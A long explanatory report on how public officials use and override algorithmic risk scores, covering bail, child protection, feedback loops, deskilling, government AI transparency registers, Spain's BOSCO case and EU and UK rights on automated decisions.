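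The algorithm's result is partly an estimate because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The comparison also counts only misconduct before trial, so a judge who releases a slightly riskier defendant to keep her from losing her children scores worse, even if most people would approve of the decision. And the study compares judges with the algorithm, not with the same judges working without it, so a judge who does worse than the algorithm may still have made better decisions because of its advice.

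Even so, other worthy aims probably do not explain the whole result. When weaker judges had just heard a case in which someone on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points. The better judges showed no such pattern. In a survey, the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors, including race, while the better ones looked at drug use and ability to pay bail, which the algorithm did not consider.

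### When an override adds something

Whether overrides help depends on the tool as well as the official. Suppose a tool gives the right yes-or-no recommendation in a share *a* of cases. An official overrides a share *h* of its wrong recommendations and a share *f* of its right ones. Each override of a wrong recommendation corrects a mistake, and each override of a right one creates a mistake. Overrides therefore improve accuracy only if

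(1 − *a*) × *h* > *a* × *f*

which is the same as

*h* / *f* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

When a tool is right 90 percent of the time, an official's overrides will fix more errors than they cause only if the official is more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. The threshold falls to about 2.3 times for a tool that is right 70 percent of the time.

Take an official who overrides half of the wrong recommendations and a tenth of the right ones. Over 1,000 cases with the 70 percent tool, this official corrects 150 mistakes and creates 70, so accuracy rises to 78 percent. With the 90 percent tool, the same official corrects 50 and creates 90, and accuracy falls to 86 percent. An agency that buys a better tool may find that overrides which used to help now do harm, although its staff are no less skilled. (The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. An official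 who mostly corrects the serious ones could do good even while accuracy falls.)

Officials are most likely to pass this test when they have relevant information that the tool lacks. Child protection staff nearly always have such information, because the scores leave out the report that prompted the decision. In the county Grimon and Mills studied, the law requires staff to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history and a low score. Staff shouldn't investigate a family with a long history if the new report doesn't describe abuse. Haim and Vaithianathan found that their tool predicted later removals from home better than staff decisions did, but even a perfect prediction of removal would not determine whether the law allows an investigation now.

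Overrides can also reduce disparities. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that if staff had followed Allegheny's tool alone, while investigating the same share of referrals overall, they would have investigated 66 percent of referrals involving Black children and 51 percent of the others. They actually investigated 62 and 53 percent. The gap was therefore 9 percentage points, about the same as before the tool was introduced, instead of 15.

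Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, ran an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency in which either managers or an algorithm chose which cases each analyst would handle. The share of cases finished on time was 5 percentage points lower when the algorithm chose. The managers were presumably using knowledge that nobody had written down to match cases to analysts in ways the algorithm couldn't.

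### Workload, targets, seniority and experience

Earlier research reviewed by Fogliato and colleagues links over-reliance to time pressure and complex tasks. The child protection teams faced both, with roughly 12 to 15 minutes for each report, and still often disagreed with the score. Time pressure alone evidently doesn't make people defer. But these teams could also consult the full record and argue with colleagues, and an official working alone through a long queue doesn't have the time or the colleagues to do this.

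Little direct evidence exists about targets. In the Peruvian experiment, the researchers also randomly varied the suggested completion date for each case, and the suggestion raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points. If a suggested date has that effect, a firm target could well push officials towards the answer that closes a file soonest, which is usually the recommended one. The experiment measured punctuality, so it can't show whether the decisions got worse.

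Junior staff also have to consider what their managers will think. One team in Douglas County worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision to close a report "because of the score". But Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that people rely on automation less when they must answer to others for their decisions. Accountability probably helps if officials must justify their decisions whether or not they follow the advice, and does harm if they must defend only departures from it.

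More years in the job seem to help officials little. The better and weaker bail judges had similar experience, and experience made little difference to how caseworkers handled a chatbot's wrong answers about food assistance. Practice at making the decision unaided may matter more. Many of Allegheny's staff had that practice, and Fogliato and colleagues ask whether workers who joined after the tool arrived would correct its mistakes as well as those staff did. If they wouldn't, an agency's overrides could get worse as older staff retire, even if the software stayed the same.

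### Remedies for over-reliance

Agencies have several plausible ways to make officials think harder about advice. Some of them take time, and there is no strong evidence that any of them makes officials more accurate in government work.

The best-studied remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the advice. Fogliato and colleagues describe the experimental results as mixed. Douglas County's teams did something close to this, and the score then changed almost nothing. In Grimon and Mills's county, teams saw the score after hearing the allegation but before they deliberated, and children had fewer injuries. The two counties differed in other ways, so the timing may not explain the difference in results. Also, people who have already committed to an answer may resist good advice as well as bad. Judging first therefore makes most sense where the tool is unreliable or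 the official has much better information.

Another remedy is to require officials to give reasons when they accept a recommendation as well as when they reject one. Research on accountability gives some reason to think this would help, but no trial in a public agency seems to have been published. Officials might soon paste in a stock phrase, and the rule would then only slow them down. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest a one-sided version, in which teams would investigate every high-risk referral unless they gave a reason not to. That would make staff follow the tool more often. Whether it would improve decisions depends on the quality of the overrides it discouraged.

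Training on a tool's known errors is also untested. The potential remedies listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* include helping users form accurate expectations of a system. Before the Colorado trial, workers studied example cases in which the score should not decide the outcome. This training may have contributed to the good results, but the trial can't isolate its effect because the same workers handled both groups of families. Douglas County's staff had three hours of training, and some admitted they hadn't read the materials or didn't know which records the score used.

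Showing uncertainty might also help, if officials look at it. In both Colorado counties, the screen gave the predicted chance that the child would be removed from home within two years, but the teams discussed only the score from 1 to 20. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, a score of 15 meant a 14 percent chance. A worker who sees 15 out of 20 could easily think removal is likely, even though about six in seven such children would stay at home. An agency could cheaply test a screen that shows the percentage without the score.

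## How scores and categories come to be taken for granted

An official who has worked with a risk score for ten years may keep thinking in its categories even when no score is shown. Comparing that official's decisions with and without the score would then understate its influence, because the score has also shaped the unaided decisions. A score can have this lasting effect because staff start to treat it as the thing it was meant to measure, because past decisions produce data that seem to confirm it, or because staff lose the skill to judge without it. The evidence for the first explanation is mostly history and argument, and the evidence for the second comes mainly from mathematical models and simulations. The best evidence on loss of skill after AI assistance comes from medicine, not public administration.

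### When "high need" means a high score

Suppose a council scores older people's need for care from 0 to 100 and calls anyone above 70 "high need". At first, the staff know that the score is an estimate. Then the council bases its budget on the number of people above 70, sets a target of visiting them within a week, and trains new staff to fill in the scoring form. A few years later, a manager who asks how many high-need people live in the area is given the number who scored above 70. This leaves out a woman who scored 62 but whose husband, who looks after her, is becoming too ill to continue. The form has no question about his health, and the council's statistics don't show that people like her are missed because they come from the same form.

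In *Sorting Things Out*, a study of classification systems, Bowker and Star (1999) call this process *naturalisation*. People join a workplace partly by learning its forms and tools, and as these become familiar, they forget that somebody chose the categories. A newcomer might ask why the cutoff is 70 and not 60, but a year later may tell the next newcomer that the woman "is a 62".

People don't have to believe in a category to be bound by it. Bowker and Star cite the observation that psychiatrists increasingly use the official manual of mental disorders to communicate with each other and with their accounting departments, though they often don't believe in its categories. A caseworker could likewise think a score is wrong and still have to use it, because funding depends on the score alone. Bowker and Star argue that every category favours some point of view and silences another, but they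 don't regard this as a reason to do without categories, since no organisation can avoid it.

Their evidence consists of historical cases, which show that naturalisation happens but not how often, or how quickly a new score would become naturalised. There are signs of its early stages in government. According to *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI systems, many of the systems turn professional expertise into predefined criteria and structured workflows. *Compounding Injustice* (2020) quotes the maker of COMPAS, an American tool for assessing offenders, as writing in 2015 that such assessments "have become accepted as established and valid methods" for organising information about offenders. The supplier was describing its own market, so the quotation is weak evidence of what prison and probation staff think.

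There is also evidence that scores and categories are not quickly taken for granted. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, concludes that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The child protection teams in Douglas County readily explained away scores they disliked. Professionals with a strong view of their own work apparently don't adopt a tool's categories just because the tool displays them. Budgets and targets may have more influence, since staff can't explain those away.

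### How people respond to their category

People may also change in response to how an agency classifies them. The philosopher Ian Hacking calls this the *looping effect* in his London Review of Books essay *Making Up People*. When experts classify people, the classification changes how those people behave and see themselves, and the experts then have to revise it.

Hacking's main example is multiple personality, which a few psychiatrists began to diagnose around 1970. Their patients had two or three personalities at first. Within a decade the average was 17, and psychiatrists came to expect this. Hacking claims that by 1985 people could understand themselves and live as "multiples", which nobody had done in 1955. He doesn't try to settle whether the disorder was real.

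Public services can have a similar effect. Many rich countries identify children with developmental problems early in their schooling and give them special help. The criteria for getting help then partly define what it means to be autistic. Hacking stresses that this does a lot of good, but it makes trends hard to interpret. An early British survey found 4.5 autistic children per 10,000, and a later American one found 57. Researchers disagreed about whether autism had become more common or doctors were using a wider definition and looking harder. An agency whose "high need" group is growing may also find it hard to tell whether more people have high needs or its staff are applying the label more widely.

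It is uncertain how far this applies to government scores, because Hacking's examples are mostly diagnoses that people know about and sometimes identify with. A claimant who knows which answers count may start to describe her life in the form's terms, and perhaps to see it that way. But a claimant who has never heard of her score can't respond to it, or organise against it the way gay activists did when they lobbied American psychiatrists to stop classifying homosexuality as an illness.

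### Predictions that change what happens

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank judges an applicant likely to default, so it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Organisations often retrain a model on recent cases to keep it accurate. Perdomo and colleagues describe this as

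*θ*ₜ₊₁ = arg min over *θ* of E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*ₜ)

Here *θ*ₜ is the current model's weights, and *Z* is a case with its facts and outcome. *D*(*θ*ₜ) is the range of cases that arises when the organisation acts on the current model. The function ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, E is the average, and "arg min" means the weights that minimise this average. The organisation therefore chooses the new weights that best fit the cases the old weights helped to produce.

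Suppose 20 percent of a group of borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises the interest enough to add 0.2 points of real risk. The bank's model first predicts 20 percent, and 24 percent default. The bank retrains the model, which then predicts 24 percent, and 24.8 percent default. With further retraining, both the prediction and the default rate settle at 25 percent. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*, because retraining it produces the same model. It would pass any test of accuracy, even though a fifth of the defaults happen only because the bank raised the interest rate in response to its own prediction.

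Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles down like this if the penalty function is smooth and strongly convex and small changes to the model have only small effects on outcomes. Otherwise it may never settle. If each point of predicted risk added more than a point of real risk, for example, the bank's predictions would rise with every retraining. Performative predictions can also be self-defeating, as when police deter crime by going where a model predicts it. The theory shows what can happen, but Perdomo and colleagues tested it only on real data combined with simulated responses.

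*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the theory also has no case in which nobody uses a model, so it can't define the effect of introducing one, which an agency would want to know. The bank can see that 25 percent of borrowers default, but its current records don't show that 20 percent would have defaulted without the model.

### Why more checks find more errors

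Decisions can also distort the data without changing anyone's behaviour. Suppose 5 percent of benefit claims contain an error in each of two equally large districts. For historical reasons, the benefits agency checks 800 claims in one district and 200 in the other.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 800 | 200 |
| Errors found | 40 | 10 |
| Share of all errors found | 80% | 20% |
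| Errors per check | 5% | 5% |

If the agency trains a model on the number of errors found, the model will recommend sending four fifths of the next 1,000 checks to District A. Those checks will again find about 40 errors there and 10 in District B. Staff could reasonably conclude that A is the problem district, and each year's figures would appear to support them. A model trained on errors per check would split the checks equally.

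*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this problem as an urn with balls of two colours, one for each neighbourhood. Each day, the police draw a ball to decide where to send an officer, then put it back. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball of that colour. When the two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the long-run split of visits is random, with odds that depend only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. If it held 40 for the first neighbourhood and 10 for the second, the first would probably end up with between 70 and 90 percent of the visits, however long the police kept collecting data.

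A small real difference in crime makes the misallocation of visits worse. If officers discover crime on 10 percent of visits to one neighbourhood and 11 percent of visits to the other, the second should get about 52 percent of the visits. In the urn model, it eventually gets all of them. Under a simpler rule, in which an agency starts with an even split and allocates each later round using only the latest counts, the second neighbourhood's share would reach 72 percent after ten rounds and 99 percent after fifty.

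Ensign and colleagues also simulated policing in two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use. Based on these estimates, the area with more drug use should have received 57 percent of the police, but the model eventually sent all of them there. Including crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

The proposed remedy is to discard more of the discoveries from places that officers visit more often. In the benefits example, the agency would discard 80 percent of the errors from District A and 20 percent of those from District B. That leaves eight from each, which matches the districts' equal error rates. In the simulations, this correction brought the split close to the true one.

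Neither this remedy nor training on rates works if the checks aren't comparable. If inspectors in each district start with the most suspicious claims, the 800 checks in District A will include more ordinary claims than the 200 in District B, and A's error rate will look too low. An agency also learns nothing about a district it never checks. Regular random checks in both districts would solve these problems, though staff would spend some time on claims that look fine.

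These results come from models and simulations, not from following a real police force or benefits agency over many years. The arithmetic is sound, so any agency that allocates checks by raw counts has reason to worry, but real agencies have other information that could weaken the loop. The same problem may affect individuals. Child protection scores rely mainly on a family's past contact with the authorities, so an investigation that finds nothing could still raise the family's next score. Bail tools have a related problem, because nobody learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. *Man and machine* reports that studies validating risk tools often pay too little attention to how the outcome data were produced.

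### Do officials lose the skill to judge unaided?

Officials who practise less may become worse at noticing when a tool is wrong. *Ontological deskilling*, an article on medical expertise, describes the usual explanation that professionals start supervising a machine instead of doing the task themselves, and that trainees get fewer chances to practise and be corrected. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) warns that caseworkers could gradually hand over critical tasks to an AI assistant in this way, but it bases this warning on other fields and doesn't measure anyone's skill.

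The skill matters because people still have to catch errors. In *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of the British public sector, one participant describes a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found the summary completely wrong. The participant said that if the social worker hadn't read it, the client might not have received the right care plan.

The best measurements of skill after AI assistance come from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for bowel growths that could become cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor works. A Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, some in the three months before their centres introduced it and some in the three months after. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of the earlier procedures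 and 22.4 percent of the later ones, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The review notes that other changes over those months, such as a different mix of patients, could explain some of the fall.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

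| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but their patients in the last phase were older and more likely to have symptoms. Adjusting for such differences almost eliminated the gain. Between the first and last phases, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

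Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some procedures when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the loss may be temporary. But their trial could have missed a real loss, since its range of uncertainty for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one.

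This evidence shows that a loss of skill is possible, perhaps within months, but we can't use it to estimate how large the loss would be in a benefits office. Spotting a growth on a screen is a quick visual task, while an official may have to interview someone and interpret a long file. Officials also rarely find out whether they were right, so they might not notice their judgement getting worse. All the doctors had learned the procedure before the studies began, so neither study covers people who, like Allegheny's newer child protection staff, started work after the tool was introduced.

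Staff could also keep their skill but change their standards. Someone who has seen a 14 percent risk displayed as "15 out of 20" for years may come to regard 14 percent as high. The experiments in which AI writing assistants changed people's opinions make this plausible but don't show that it happens.

### Is any of this new?

Yeung (2023), in *The New Public Analytics as an Emerging Paradigm in Public Sector Administration*, sees these problems as part of a wider change in government. Since about 2010, she argues, agencies have copied the data methods of successful technology companies. But people who depend on a public service usually can't go elsewhere, as a company's unhappy customers often can. And while a company can tell its software to maximise profit, a public service has several competing aims, so someone has to decide what its software should optimise. Agencies often leave that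 decision to developers who may not realise they are making a political choice.

The result tends to suit the agency. Yeung's examples include Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal, where people had to prove the system wrong. Britain's Universal Credit system was designed for online claims, but people couldn't appeal online. In Arkansas, software that assessed disabled people's care recorded a person with an amputated foot as having "no foot problems". In Yeung's view, such systems treat people as sets of data points, while agencies present the choices behind the systems as mere process improvements.

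Yeung's examples are well-known failures, so they show that these things have happened but not how common they are. She calls her observations tentative and bases them mainly on Britain. She also accepts that officials have always made value judgements when deciding how to run a service.

The main reply to her builds on that concession. Bowker and Star's cases include death certificates and the racial classifications that South Africa's apartheid government recorded in passbooks, none of which needed modern data analysis. Yeung herself mentions a map of where Jews lived that Amsterdam's statistics office produced in 1941, under Nazi occupation. Professional habits can be even harder to see than forms. If a clerk quietly distrusts single mothers, no rule records it. By contrast, researchers could show that an American health algorithm underrated Black patients' needs because they could compare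 its scores with medical records.

The reply is right that governments fixed categories long before they had software, and that software can make a category easier to examine. But it doesn't address Yeung's concern about scale. A badly chosen cut-off affects everyone the agency scores, whereas a clerk's prejudice affects only that clerk's cases. Clerks also disagree with one another, which reminds them that categories involve judgement. When every assessor has to accept the same computed level, as in Australian aged care, they are less likely to find out that a colleague would have chosen differently.

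## What governments publish about the tools they use

When staff take a tool's categories for granted, outsiders may be more likely to question them, but outsiders must first learn what the categories are. Several governments now publish lists or assessments of the software their agencies use. To recognise a default in one of these documents, a reader needs to know which actions the tool can recommend, where the cut-offs are, who chose them, and what happens to a case if nobody acts. The reader also needs to know what an official must do to override the tool and how often officials do it.

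### The US inventory of AI uses

An agency could fit all this on one page, as the table does for Kentucky's 2011 bail reform. The table also shows which of these facts have a field on the form that US federal agencies complete for each AI tool. Kentucky's courts don't have to complete that form, but the comparison shows how much an agency could leave out while still filling it in truthfully.

| What a reader needs | Kentucky's answer | Field on the US form |
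|---|---|---|
| Recommended actions | Release without money bail for scores of 0–13, no recommendation from 14 up | A description of the system's outputs |
| Cut-off and who chose it | 14, chosen by the legislature | None |
| What happens if nobody acts | The defendant stays in jail | None |
| Steps to override | Give a short reason on the phone | None |
| Override rate | 63 percent for the median judge | None |

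The fields come from *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), which the White House budget office (OMB) issued to agencies. If a tool is in use and the agency considers it "high-impact", the agency must also answer questions about safeguards, such as whether the tool has a fail-safe and whether people can appeal. It answers most of them by choosing from a list. If the agency answers yes to both of those questions, a reader still wouldn't know whether an official can override the tool in ten seconds or needs a supervisor's signature.

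Agencies other than the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies must publish their AI inventories every year. They can withhold details that the law protects, but not to avoid embarrassment. They can also list some common uses together, such as writing first drafts of documents and summarizing long reports, unless a use is high-impact. An agency that treated claimants' files as long reports might disclose only that it uses AI for summaries.

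The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 445 of them as high-impact and finds more than 85 percent of the high-impact tools in use lack some of the required information about risks. The total is a poor measure of how much AI agencies use. For example, NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425 mainly because it began reporting research projects it had previously left out, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

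The definition of "high-impact" matters more for defaults. Under President Biden, agencies had to give extra information about tools that would "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting people's rights or safety. Under President Trump, they must do so only if the tool's output is "the principal basis" for the outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the two years and found that 85 percent of the tools in the old category stayed in the new one. Thirty-two dropped out, more than half of them because the agency said the tool wasn't the principal basis for a decision. FedScoop reports that agencies presumed 110 uses in the 2025 inventory to be high-impact but later decided they weren't. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policy, thinks the new wording confuses some officials and gives others a loophole.

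The old wording was much better for this purpose. Kentucky's recommendation changed many bail decisions, but judges rejected it more often than they followed it, so it could hardly have been the principal basis for those decisions. An agency with a similar tool could decide in good faith not to classify it as high-impact.

### British, Canadian and Dutch disclosures

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard applies a test closer to the old American one. According to the UK government's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, the standard is most relevant to tools that significantly influence decisions with a public effect, such as eligibility for a programme, or that deal directly with the public. Central government departments and many of their attached public bodies must publish a record for each tool in scope. Each record has a plain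 summary for the public and a more detailed part for experts, which covers how staff review the tool's output and how people can appeal. An agency could describe its override steps there, but the form has no separate field for how often staff override the tool.

*Designing transparency for government AI*, a 2026 article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports 125 published records. By the end of 2025, departments had met a commitment to publish records for all the tools they had identified as in scope that March, so the list is complete only if they identified every tool that was in scope. The commitment didn't cover their associated public bodies. The American total is much larger, but it includes research projects, pilots and tools that agencies have stopped using, so it doesn't mean that the United States is more open.

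Canada requires federal departments to complete a risk questionnaire and publish the result before they start using a system that makes or supports decisions about people's rights or benefits. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 questions about risks and 34 about measures to reduce them. The answers produce a percentage score, which places the system at one of four impact levels. A system that scores 50 percent has a "moderate" impact and one that scores 51 percent has a "high" one, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The level determines which safeguards the department must adopt, so a department near a cut-off has a reason to describe its system as slightly less risky.

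A first assessment can't contain an override rate, because no official has used the system yet. Departments must update their assessments on a schedule and whenever the system changes, so they could add the rate later. Requiring them to add it would probably improve the Canadian documents more than any extra question about risk.

The Netherlands opened a public algorithm register in December 2022, after the childcare benefits affair. Agencies use it to describe a tool's purpose, its data and people's role in the decision. The standard form doesn't require them to report how often staff override the tool. Agencies began publishing there voluntarily, so a missing entry was never proof that an agency had no such tool.

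A list limited to AI may also miss tools that follow fixed rules, such as Kentucky's points table or the Spanish software that led to a major court ruling on access to a government algorithm.

### Spain's BOSCO case

Spain gives poorer households a discount on their electricity bills, the *bono social*. Energy companies check whether applicants qualify using BOSCO, a program owned by the ministry responsible for energy. In 2018, Civio, a Spanish foundation that investigates public bodies, received dozens of calls from people whose applications had failed although they seemed to qualify. Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's source code, a description of what the program did, and its test cases.

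The ministry refused, so Civio complained to Spain's transparency council, which in February 2019 ordered the ministry to release the specification and test results but not the code. The specification alone revealed a serious error. BOSCO automatically rejected widows who had ticked a box saying they were pensioners, even if their income was low enough for the discount, according to Canòdrom's *When the Supreme Court wakes you up from your nap*. BOSCO didn't tell them they had ticked the wrong box.

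Only 1.1 million of a possible 5.5 million people were receiving the discount in 2019, according to Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019). Civio blamed the software, but also the complicated application process and the lack of information about rejections, so we can't tell how many people BOSCO wrongly excluded.

Civio sued for the code because it might contain other errors, but lost in 2021 and again on appeal in 2024. Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the Supreme Court judgment, sets out the lower court's reasons. The state owned the copyright, and a ministry technology official had warned that attackers could find unknown weaknesses in the code and use them to reach databases recording people's income, disabilities or experience of domestic violence. The government's lawyer added that courts could still review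 any refusal of the subsidy, since its legality depended on the subsidy rules, not the software.

That last argument is partly right, because a judge could compare one widow's income with the legal limit and overturn her refusal without reading any code. But the widow would have to suspect a mistake and bring a case, and winning wouldn't help other widows unless somebody worked out why the program had rejected her. The copyright argument is weaker, because a program that applies Spanish subsidy rules has no obvious buyer and the state had little to lose by publishing it.

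On 11 September 2025, the Supreme Court ruled for Civio and ordered the government to release the code. The court described access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce, according to FSFE (2026), a free-software association. Authorities can still cite security or intellectual property to withhold a program's code, but they have to weigh these against the public interest in each case.

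Civio was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025, seven years after requesting it, and made enforcing the ruling one of its aims for 2026. It had also counted 1,266 cases between 2015 and March 2025 in which Spanish authorities failed to comply with transparency rulings. In August 2026, Civio was preparing to use the judgment in new requests about social security and employment algorithms, according to *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026).

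Courts elsewhere may be less receptive. In July 2026, India's Supreme Court refused to consider a petition for access to the code of its own case management software and raised concerns about security and privacy (Jain, 2026, *Supreme Court Rejects PIL Seeking Access To Source Code*).

Even the complete code wouldn't include everything a reader needs to know. It should show BOSCO's cut-offs and how the program handles an incomplete form, but not how many applicants it rejected or whether an energy company's employee could do anything about a rejection that looked wrong.

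### Would publication help people cheat?

The Home Office used this argument to withhold parts of its IPIC manuals. The argument is strongest when an agency is looking for people who hide the truth. Suppose a fraud model flags claims that report income in round numbers. If the agency publishes this rule, dishonest claimants will report €1,013 instead of €1,000, and the model will flag mostly honest people who round their figures.

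Eligibility rules are different, because the law already sets the income limit and the agency can check an applicant's income against tax records. A widow who learns not to tick the wrong box isn't cheating. Kentucky's points table is somewhere in between. A defendant with 14 points, two of them for having no verified address, could get down to 12 by asking a relative to confirm where he lives, which would qualify him for a release recommendation under the law. A real address gives the court useful information, and the officer who verifies it has a chance to catch a false one.

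There is little direct evidence on how much publishing fraud indicators increases cheating, so agencies should have some room to keep the indicators secret. They could still publish how often officials override a fraud tool's flags.

### Security and unread documents

The Spanish official's warning about attackers applies to publishing code, and hardly at all to publishing a plain description of the rules. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) replies that experts widely discourage relying on secrecy for security, and that Spain published the code of its Covid-tracking app without problems. One app is weak evidence, and an old program not written for publication could well be riskier. The ministry could have had someone look for weaknesses and fix them before releasing the code. Civio also offered to accept only the part of the code that makes the decision, which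 would have let it check the legal criteria without seeing how BOSCO connects to other databases.

People may not read what governments publish, or may learn nothing from it. Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. Researchers found that many were hard to locate or told readers little of value (ADM+S, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026).

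But a document can be useful even if very few people read it. Most applicants for the electricity discount will never open BOSCO's specification, but one organisation did, and that is how the error came to light. Analysts at Brookings could find the gaps in the American inventory partly because agencies must publish it as data that a computer can sort. Specialists can check a long document for everyone else, provided it contains the rules, such as the cut-off, and not just the agency's principles.

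If override rates are published, managers who dislike a high figure might press staff to accept more recommendations. A low rate could mean either that the tool is good or that nobody checks its recommendations. A single average can also hide a one-sided pattern like that of the American immigration officers, so an agency should publish a rate for each recommended action.

### Telling the person affected

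Informing the public doesn't necessarily inform the person whose case it is. A register entry for BOSCO would have been of little use to a widow who didn't know that a program had rejected her. She needed to be told which answer had caused the rejection and how to correct it.

A letter to each widow wouldn't have been enough either, because she would have learned about her own application but not that the program was rejecting others for the same reason. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has separate rules requiring departments to publish their assessments and to notify people before a decision. But a notice can contain very little information. The notice about AI in Kémy Adé's refusal letter, for example, didn't explain where the wrong job duties had come from, so she had to work it out herself.

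## Legal rights to explanation, human review and appeal

Kémy Adé's refusal letter said that an officer, not AI, had made the decision. Such a statement can also affect an applicant's legal rights. Many safeguards, including the right to have a person reconsider the case, cover only decisions that software makes without real human involvement. If an official accepts the software's recommendation, the law may treat the result as an ordinary human decision, even if the official would have decided differently without the recommendation.

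### When a score counts as a decision

The main European rule, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the refusal of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it and protects the person's rights. A benefits agency will usually need such a law.

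An agency can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an official approve every result without reading it, because European data protection authorities say that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. It is less clear whether Article 22 applies when an official reads the file but relies heavily on a score.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered credit scoring in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that lenders made the decisions.

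The CJEU ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU worried that otherwise nobody would have to explain the refusal, since SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The same problem could arise if a contractor scores benefit claims for a public agency.

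The judgment closes part of the gap, but whether it applies depends on how closely the decision-maker follows the score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, notes that the court relied on the German court's description of what banks do. Kentucky's judges rejected the recommendation for lenient bail more often than they followed it, so a European court would probably not say they drew strongly on it. Yet the recommendation changed the outcome for about 15 in every 100 defendants it covered. Conversely, officials might agree with a score in 95 percent of cases because they would have made the same decisions without it. The court's test is therefore a rough guide to a score's influence.

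The CJEU also called Article 22 a prohibition, which applies even if the affected person never invokes it. The European Commission has tried to change this reading. National governments agreed on a position on a wider reform of the GDPR in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but the reform isn't law yet.

### What an explanation has to contain

A phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as too weak. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested her credit was very good. The full judgment, on the legal database BAILII, describes how hard it was to find out why.

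The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to explain its logic, and the firm went to court, claiming that the logic was a trade secret. The firm lost in October 2019 but provided nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the firm had already done enough, so the woman had to sue again. Her second case led to the CJEU's judgment of February 2025, more than five years after the first ruling.

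The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that an organisation actually applied to their data. They must be able to understand which data it used and how. Providing a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation isn't enough, because few people could follow it. The court's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests telling the person how much different data would have changed the result. An organisation that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see.

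A good explanation of a decision on a benefit claim might read, "You scored 58 and needed 60. Needing help to wash would have added 6 points." The claimant can then check whether the form records her needs correctly, but she still won't know why the cut-off is 60 or whether 6 points is a fair weight. The right to an explanation also covers only automated decisions, so if an official used a score to help decide her case, she may first have to argue that the SCHUFA judgment applies.

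### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

Britain kept a version of Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it on 5 February 2026 with new rules under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. People must be told about significant automated decisions and be able to comment on them, contest them and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, as many disability and care decisions do.

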